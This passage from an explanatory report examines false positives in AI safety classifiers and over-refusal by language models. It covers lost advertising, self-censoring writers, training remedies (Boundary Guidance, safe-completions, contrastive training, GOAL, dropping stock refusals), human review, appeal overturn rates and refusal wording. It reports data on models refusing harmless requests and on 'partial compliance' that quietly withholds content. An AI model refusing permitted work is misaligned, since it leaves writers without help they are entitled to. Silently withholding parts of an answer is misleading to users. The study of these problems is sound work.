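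### Weaker substitutes

A system that doesn't refuse outright may still give a writer a less useful answer. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, the median moderated answer had 398 characters, about 56% fewer than the unmoderated median of 906. Refusals are naturally short, and some of the prompts warranted them. But the moderated answers also included evasions and partial replies, which a writer may not recognise as the result of a safety check. Someone who asks for background on a sensitive subject can then publish a less complete article without knowing that anything was left out.

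Publishers may underestimate this problem if they test a model only through its developer interface. *Dual Standards* compared Gemini's and ChatGPT's answers to the same 100 sensitive prompts through their developer interfaces and public websites. GPT-4o classified 18% of answers from each website as moderated, compared with 9% from Gemini's interface and 13% from ChatGPT's. A trained classifier gave much higher rates, 82% for the websites and 58% for the interfaces. The size of the difference is very uncertain, but both methods found more moderation on the websites, where freelance writers are more likely to work.

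Some publishers also run a separate test for AI authorship, and a disputed flag can do similar harm. Friedman (2026), in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*, describes an author whose agent dropped her after a British publisher's detector raised suspicions, even though she had produced 11 drafts, character notes and plotting plans.

### Lost advertising

Keyword blocking by advertisers is the closest everyday example of false alarms about published writing costing publishers money. An advertiser lists words such as "shooting" or "abuse", and its advertising system keeps its adverts off pages that contain them. The article still appears, and the publisher has broken no policy, but fewer advertisers compete for the space beside it. A publisher can therefore lose income on a report about a film shoot, as it can on a report about a murder.

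Replacing the word list with a language model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) gives examples of models flagging inoffensive text that contains positive wording or wording about events. It warns that such mistakes could keep suitable advertising off harmless pages.

A publisher loses less than the value of the blocked adverts if other advertisers take the space. Suppose an article gets 100,000 views and would normally earn $1,000, or $10 per 1,000 views. Advertisers who would have paid $400 of that block articles containing the word "shooting". If others fill the same space at half the price, the publisher loses $200. Counting every blocked advert as lost income would give $400, twice the actual loss.

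The audits of moderation services count flags and scores, not income, so they can't show how much publishers lose across the industry. A publisher can estimate its own loss by comparing income per 1,000 views on articles that contain commonly blocked words with income on similar articles that don't. Anyone who publishes a broader estimate should say who paid for it. A high figure benefits trade bodies that campaign for news publishers and companies that sell alternatives to keyword lists, while a low one benefits companies that sell the lists.

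### Subjects that writers stop covering

Writers who expect a classifier to block their work may avoid the subject. Hartmann and colleagues cite research on disabled people whose posts about disability had been wrongly removed. Some began to censor themselves, and some left the platforms. The company Chaosium made the same kind of adjustment when it renamed one of its gods. The loss of books and articles that nobody writes is much harder to measure, because a classifier's logs contain only the texts that people submit.

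The classifier can even look better when writers avoid subjects it often flags. Suppose the court reporters in the earlier example tire of the delays and file 250 reports a month instead of 500. The classifier still wrongly flags 20% of their reports, so false alarms on their work fall from 100 to 50. The publisher's overall false-positive rate falls from 2% to about 1.5%, and its review time falls by 12.5 hours a month. A manager who watched only those two figures would see an improvement, although the classifier had not changed and the paper was covering half as many court cases.

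## What reduces false positives without letting more harmful text through?

Raising the threshold is the easiest way to reduce false positives, but it lets more violations through. A real improvement lowers one error rate without raising the other. Suppose a publisher's classifier flags 2% of legitimate drafts and misses 5% of violations, and a new version flags 1% and misses 8%. The old version might have produced the same figures with a higher threshold. To check, the publisher can lower the new version's threshold until it also misses 5%, then measure the share of legitimate drafts it flags. If that share is 1.9%, nearly all of the apparent improvement came from the threshold.

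Cascades, better-written rules and verified access can all reduce false positives without letting more harmful text through. Cascades use more computing, better-written rules are clearer, and verified access adds information about the user. A fallback only makes each false alarm less harmful. The remaining remedies change either the model that writes the text or what happens after the classifier flags it.

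### Steering the writing model away from the threshold

Classifiers are least reliable on texts that score close to the threshold, so a company that controls both the writing model and the classifier can train the model to produce fewer of them. Training the model simply to get past the filter can have the opposite effect. An answer that scores 0.49 passes a threshold of 0.5, and nothing pushes the model to make it any clearer. Ball and Haupt propose a different reward, which they call Boundary Guidance:

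R(x, y) = u(x, y) + |t(x, y) − 0.5|

Here u is a separate model's rating of how useful answer y is to prompt x, and t is the classifier's score. The second term is the score's distance from the threshold of 0.5. An answer that scores 0.49 gets 0.01 from this term, and one that scores 0.05 or 0.95 gets 0.45. High scores are rewarded too because a filter can reliably block text that is obviously unsafe.

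Ball and Haupt trained four small models this way on 7,880 prompts, which included attempts to get around safety rules, harmful questions and ordinary instructions. They ran each model with its filter and had GPT-4.1 judge the results. A blocked answer counted as harmless but unhelpful.

| Model | Helpfulness before training | Change | Harmfulness before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13 | +0.13 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
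| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 | +0.03 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.63 | +0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77 | −0.05 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Harmfulness fell in every model, and none became significantly less helpful, so the improvement is more than a shift in the threshold. But the improvement is mainly that less harmful text gets through. Before training, at least 99% of the answers to ordinary instructions already scored below 0.1 or above 0.9, which left few borderline cases to fix. The main results are also judges' ratings, not false-positive rates. A test on court reports or medical leaflets would give better evidence about false alarms.

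The method adds no computing once the model is in use, but during training two extra models must score every trial answer. It may also need repeating when the classifier changes, which Ball and Haupt leave for future work. It doesn't help a publisher that screens drafts written by other people's models.

A more serious problem is that the second term rewards the classifier's confidence even when the classifier is wrong, so harmful text that it confidently labels safe gets as much reward as text that really is safe. Ball and Haupt acknowledge this risk, and their tests with weaker classifiers show that the choice of classifier matters. When they used ShieldGemma 2B and left the usefulness rating out of the reward, the 7-billion-parameter model's helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10. With the same simplified reward and the original classifier, the smallest model ended up refusing nearly everything.

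### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI used to train its models to answer a request fully if they judged it acceptable and refuse it otherwise. The decision could depend on how the request was worded. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material but refused a blunter request for the same information.

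Their alternative, safe-completion training, rewards the model for its answer:

r = h · s

Both scores run from 0 to 1. The safety score s is 1 if the answer follows the policy and 0 if it seriously breaks it. The helpfulness score h counts direct help with the task and indirect help, such as a clear explanation or a safe alternative. Suppose a detailed answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, a general overview scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and a bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. The rewards are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, so the model learns to give the overview.

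Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models, one with each method, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on the rest. Its safe answers were slightly more helpful on harmless and dual-use requests. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two models were equally safe, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

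These results nearly meet the standard of lowering one error while holding the other steady, although helpfulness measures false refusals only indirectly. The largest gain in helpfulness, more than a full point, was on malicious requests, where refusing is usually right and the model mostly wrote better refusals. OpenAI had also revised its policy on crime to allow general information that it previously prohibited, so some of the extra helpfulness may come from looser rules.

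Because OpenAI wrote the policy and built the automated graders, Yuan and colleagues also had outside reviewers compare answers to 2,000 prompts without seeing the policy. The reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. The automated tests showed one small loss of safety, on malicious requests for help with crime, but Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mostly minor.

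Giving only a safe overview requires policy writers to define how much detail is too much for each subject, and it withholds detail that specialists need. A licensed fireworks technician who gets general advice and a list of standards still lacks the figures she asked for. The overview may also not reach the user if a separate classifier blocks the whole subject, as Fable 5's original biology classifier did.

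### Training on look-alike prompts

The stage that Lu and colleagues added before ordinary safety training uses contrastive training, which compares the model's internal representations of prompts in pairs. It pulls together the representations of two prompts of the same kind and pushes apart those of a harmful prompt and a harmless look-alike, with the strongest push for pairs the model distinguishes least well.

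The table compares models trained with and without this extra stage, on harmless prompts from two collections that the stage did not use:

| Model and training | OR-Bench prompts answered | CoCoNot prompts answered | Harmful prompts handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ordinary | 72% | 88% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, contrastive | 83% | 98% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 34% | 87% | 95% |
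| Qwen2.5-7B, contrastive | 71% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary | 59% | 94% | 93% |
| Llama 3 8B, contrastive | 85% | 99% | 91% |

The smallest model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts, which moving a threshold cannot achieve. The other two answered far more harmless prompts but became slightly less safe. Adding the look-alikes to ordinary training, without the contrastive stage, raised Qwen2.5-7B's OR-Bench result only to 53% and left Llama's at 59%, so the contrastive stage itself made a difference.

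It also reduced the models' knowledge somewhat. Llama's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, fell from 45% to 39%. A judge model chose the contrastive versions of the two larger models over the ordinary versions only about 46% of the time.

A later comparison casts doubt on how widely the method works. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) retrained it on their own data and compared it with plain fine-tuning on the same kinds of examples. Across three models, it answered more harmless prompts than plain fine-tuning in only 7 of 15 tests and was less safe in all six safety tests. Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and they started from chat models that already had safety training, whereas Lu and colleagues designed theirs to be used before such training. However, a company repairing an existing chatbot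 would usually also start from a model that already had safety training.

Their own method, GOAL, also pushes the two kinds of prompt apart, but adds a correction to each training step. Training on harmful prompts tends to change a model's weights in a few shared directions, which together make it refuse more. When GOAL trains on a harmless look-alike, it removes the part of the update that lies along those directions:

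g̃ = g − Pg

Here g is the proposed change to the weights and Pg is the part along the refusal directions. Models trained with GOAL answered more harmless prompts than models with plain fine-tuning in all 15 tests, and were at least as safe in all six safety tests. This is the clearest success among these training methods, but the results come from the method's developers and cover only three old models, two versions of Llama 2 and the first Gemma. Nobody has yet shown that GOAL works on a current frontier model.

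### Leaving out the stock refusal

Part of the problem may lie in the sentence "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split the refusals in a safety dataset into that stock statement and the reason that follows it. They then trained models on 256 harmful prompts with different parts of the refusal, along with 1,024 ordinary examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts answered was:

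| Refusals used in training | Harmless, XSTest | Harmless, OKTest | Harmful, AdvBench | Harmful, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock statement and reason | 39% | 41% | 2% | 2% |
| Stock statement only | 48% | 44% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 60% | 2% | 6% |
| Reason only, naming the request | 80% | 72% | 4% | 5% |
| Reason only, in general terms | 66% | 60% | 3% | 2% |

Dropping the stock statement greatly reduced false refusals, but the model also answered more of the harmful prompts in one set. The last row is the fairest comparison because the harmful columns barely change, while the share of harmless XSTest prompts answered rises from 39% to 66%. With Mistral 7B, removing the statement raised the XSTest figure from 49% to 75%, but harmful answers also rose, from 1% to 4% on AdvBench and from 0% to 6% on MaliciousInstruct. Some of Mistral's improvement may therefore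 come from a more lenient threshold.

Kim and Kim argue that a fixed opening teaches the model to connect words such as "kill" with that opening and pay less attention to the rest of the request. When they added the stock statement only to training examples containing "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless prompts with that word, down from 88%, while its results for most other keywords hardly changed. Even the opening "Thank you for asking!" caused many false refusals when it preceded every reason. Using 15 different refusal statements helped, but less than leaving such statements out.

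This is the easiest of the training remedies, since it only requires rewriting some examples. It also worked without any training when Kim and Kim put the rewritten refusals in the prompt as examples. The main doubt is whether it matters for commercial models, which have had far more safety training than these small ones. The improved Llama model still failed to answer 29% of the harmless XSTest prompts. A reply that explains why something is dangerous without saying "I can't help" may also leave the user unsure whether it is a refusal, and software that searches for refusal phrases may fail to detect it.

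### Human review, and texts nobody may read

Human review reduces false positives if reviewers judge flagged texts better than the classifier does. The publisher's classifier flags 200 legitimate drafts and 95 violations a month. Suppose it misses another 5 violations, and reviewers release 90% of the flagged legitimate drafts and 5% of the flagged violations. False alarms then fall from 200 to 20, but misses rise from 5 to about 10. The publisher could lower the classifier's threshold to bring misses back down, but that would add to the 74 hours reviewers already spend.

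Reviewers also disagree most about borderline texts, which are the texts that confidence-ranked review sends them. They may defer to the classifier if they know it flagged everything in the queue. Mixing in some unflagged drafts without telling them would show whether they do, but it would also give them more to read.

Some business customers buy AI services on the condition that the provider's staff never see their texts, which rules out human review. *CorrectGuard*, a Microsoft study (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), tested whether a second model could check a guard model's decisions in such cases. The second model is given the text and the decision, and predicts whether the decision is right. The study tested it on each of 13 datasets, using examples only from the other 12.

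Granite Guardian, the weakest of three guard models, was right 58% of the time on average. The best checker, GPT-5.4 with ten worked examples, correctly judged whether Granite Guardian's decisions were right 84% of the time. Reversing every decision the checker considered wrong would therefore have raised Granite Guardian's accuracy to 84%. Doing the same for the other two guard models would have raised their accuracy from 68% to 79% and from 69% to 83%.

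Those gains don't show that false positives fell. The guard models wrongly flagged only 6% to 10% of safe texts but missed 46% to 59% of unsafe ones, so many of the corrections were probably to unsafe texts they had missed. With Qwen3Guard, even the best checker improved accuracy on only 6 of the 13 datasets. When Faulkner and colleagues used the predictions to hold back doubtful decisions, they could keep between 37.5% and 52% of the guard models' decisions at an error rate of 15%. The rest would need a second review, which these privacy rules don't allow a person to do.

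Running a large model on every decision is expensive, and some customers don't want another model reading their texts. Faulkner and colleagues tried replacing each text with a scrambled numerical fingerprint, which changed accuracy by between −0.5 and +3.1 percentage points. Stricter privacy protection removed most of the benefit.

### What overturn rates reveal

An appeal lets the writer ask for another decision. Handling appeals takes less work than reviewing every flag because most people don't appeal, but the text stays blocked until the appeal is decided, which may be too long for a news report. The EU's Digital Services Act requires larger online platforms to offer free appeals and forbids them from deciding appeals by automated means alone. Platforms must also report how many decisions they reverse.

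The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that reviewers reverse. It is easy to mistake for the share of flags that were wrong. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 texts, of which 600 are legitimate, and reviewers decide every appeal correctly. The overturn rate then depends on who appeals:

| Legitimate writers who appeal | Violators who appeal | Appeals | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
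| 10% | 5% | 60 + 20 = 80 | 75% |
| 10% | 30% | 60 + 120 = 180 | 33% |
| 2% | 5% | 12 + 20 = 32 | 38% |

In every row, 60% of the flags were wrong. A low overturn rate may mean that the classifier is accurate, that violators appeal freely, or that legitimate writers have given up appealing. The number of reversals is more informative than the rate because it sets a minimum. If 60 flags were correctly reversed, there were at least 60 false alarms, but the total could be 600. To estimate the total, the operator needs to review a random sample of flags, including those that nobody appealed.

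Appeals also provide no data on misses, because nobody appeals when a harmful text gets through. An operator that raises the threshold whenever its overturn rate looks high will let more violations through without noticing. It would do better to look for kinds of text that recur among the reversed decisions, such as news reports that quote slurs, and retrain the classifier on them alongside similar texts that do break the policy. It can then compare false alarms before and after retraining at the same miss rate.

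### How people react to different refusals

The wording of a refusal can't make the decision correct, but it affects how much harm a wrong one does. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the United States to rate eight chatbot responses each. Participants received a request along with a motive to imagine. Someone asking for classic jokes, for instance, might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people. The chatbot then answered fully or in one of four other ways:

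- a direct refusal with no reason
- a refusal with an explanation
- a redirection, which declined the request and offered related information
- partial compliance, which gave general information without usable detail and never said that it was holding anything back

People liked full answers best, even when they were playing someone with a harmful motive. Partial compliance came next, lowering ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Explanations and redirections fell between partial compliance and direct refusal, with explanations doing slightly better, especially on transparency. Overall, the imagined motive had little effect on ratings, which depended most on whether the response matched what the person expected.

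Zheng and colleagues' results don't quite support their conclusion that designers should concentrate on writing thoughtful refusals instead of detecting intent. If people prefer full answers even to harmful requests, a company can't use their satisfaction to decide which requests to refuse. In the study, good intent detection helped direct refusals at the right people. The participants were also playing roles in single exchanges, and someone with a real deadline might react differently.

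Partial compliance, which Zheng and colleagues describe as creating "an illusion of compliance", also raises the same honesty problem as Anthropic's hidden safeguard. One solution is to give the same general information and state what is missing, as OpenAI's safe completions often do. The study did not test that approach. The closest strategy it tested was redirection, which people liked less than partial compliance, so people may like partial compliance partly because it hides what is missing.

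*You Shouldn't Have Asked* examined how 16 models responded to 200 harmful prompts and found that most gave ethical reasons when they refused, in effect blaming the user for asking. That may suit a malicious request, but it also accuses users whose legitimate requests were refused by mistake. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes steering a model's refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests it refuses. By design, this should leave the rates of false positives and missed harmful requests unchanged.

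A useful notice would include the rule involved, whether a classifier or the model made the decision, and how to appeal. This takes little work to add, although if a classifier returns only a score, the notice can't give a reason beyond the classifier's category. The main objection is that detailed reasons help people probe the safeguard. Naming the category without quoting the words that triggered the decision reveals much less, and still lets a legitimate user rephrase the request or challenge the decision.

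Gentler refusals can also justify blocking more legitimate texts, because they make each false alarm less harmful. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the cost rule sets the threshold at 0.20. If better wording then halves the harm of each false alarm, the threshold falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 4), or about 0.11.
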